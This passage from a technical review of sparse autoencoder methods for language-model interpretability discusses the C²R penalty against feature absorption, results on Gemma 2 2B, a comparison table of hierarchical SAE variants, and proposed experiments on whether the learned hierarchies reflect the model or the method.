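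$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \frac{\lambda_C}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2\,\big(\|z_i\| + \|z_{j(i)}\|\big)$$

Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 in four inputs. If one latent fires on all four, its list of activations has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. If two latents fire on two inputs each, their lengths add up to $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. An L1 penalty would be 4 in both cases, so only the new penalty is lower for the single latent. The weight $\rho_i^2$ restricts the penalty to latents with similar directions and also encourages those directions to move apart.

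Jin and colleagues prove for a pair of latents that the penalty counteracts absorption when the absorbed share is above a threshold. Below that threshold, the penalty encourages more absorption. The threshold is one third in the four-feature toy model of Chanin and colleagues, and it works out to about 10% for the median pair that Jin and colleagues measured in their trained SAEs. The pressure to separate similar directions may reduce absorption further, but the proof doesn't guarantee that absorption disappears.

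They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 100 active and five random seeds for each method.

| SAE | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Average cosine with the most similar latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 |

Jin and colleagues write that C²R consistently had the least absorption, but in their own figures the Matryoshka SAE has about half as much. The difference in splitting between C²R and BatchTopK is smaller than the variation between BatchTopK runs. C²R's clearest advantages are that its latents overlap less and it reconstructs as well as BatchTopK. It also adds little training time, because the researchers compute the penalty only every fifth step and search for similar latents in smaller blocks.

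The main risk is that the penalty would also push apart latents that aren't redundant. Latents for neighbouring days or months, for example, can have similar directions because the concepts are alike. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions partly overlap.

### How the methods compare

For matching pursuit and HSAE, the table uses the tests by Cao and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues.

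| Method | What it assumes about concepts | More than one dictionary size? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Broad concepts account for more of the activations than narrow ones | Yes, 4,000 to 65,000 | Gemma 2 2B, small story and chess models |
| Matching pursuit | A narrow concept adds something perpendicular to the broad one | No, about 24,000 | GPT-2 small |
| HSAE | Each concept has at most one parent | No, 30,720 | Gemma 2 2B |
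| Tree SAE | Each concept has at most one parent and never occurs without it | Yes, 6,000 to 49,000 | GPT-2 small |
| AG-SAE | A concept can have any number of parents, all usually present with it | Main results at 30,720 only | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3.5 2B |
| C²R | Latents with similar directions represent the same concept | Main results at 65,536 only | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3 8B |

Splitting occurs as a dictionary grows, but only Matryoshka and Tree SAE have results over a wide range of sizes. None of the comparisons varies dictionary size and L0 independently over a wide range, so they can't show how much of the benefit would remain if an ordinary SAE had more active latents.

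### Is the hierarchy the model's or the method's?

We can't answer this question with artificial data, because each method has done well on data that fits its own assumptions. The Matryoshka SAE recovered features arranged in a tree, but Shen and colleagues built data in which a third of the 24 features had two parents. On that data, AG-SAE found every feature and every set of parents, while the Matryoshka SAE found 19 features and Tree SAE found 10. Nabeshima asks whether it is reasonable to expect an SAE to learn the features in such a toy model.

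Checks on the latents themselves can also be too easy to pass. Grandien and colleagues list requirements for a meaningful hierarchy. For example, a parent should fire whenever its child does, siblings should resemble one another, and an active parent should often have at least one active child. Tree SAE meets the first requirement automatically, whatever parent it assigns. The other requirements are more informative, but they concern how latents relate to inputs and to one another, and none involves the language model's output.

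The ordinary SAE in the comparison by Shen and colleagues is better evidence that some of the structure doesn't come from the training method. Nothing in its training favoured a hierarchy, yet a language model judged 69% of its single-parent links sensible. Those links could still reflect how often words occur together, as Nava and Wyart propose, even if the model being studied doesn't use the parent concept.

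A control experiment could show how much structure a method adds that isn't in the data. Researchers could take a trained SAE's latents, make them fire independently at their usual rates, and train each method on the resulting artificial activations. Any deep hierarchy found in these activations would be an artifact of the method. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test with 32 false relations in their artificial data. AG-SAE rejected all 32, Tree SAE rejected 28, and HSAE rejected 25.

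Testing whether the model uses a broad concept requires changing its activations. Researchers could learn a "female" direction from some names, remove it from the activations of others, including names too rare to have their own latents, and measure whether the model becomes less likely to continue with "she". If the effect is about the same for every name, the model probably relies on one shared direction, and a broad latent along that direction represents something the model uses. If each name needs a different direction, the broad latent only summarizes the narrow ones. The experiment should also compare the latent's direction with the one learned from the names, since nesting can tilt a broad latent towards its most common children.
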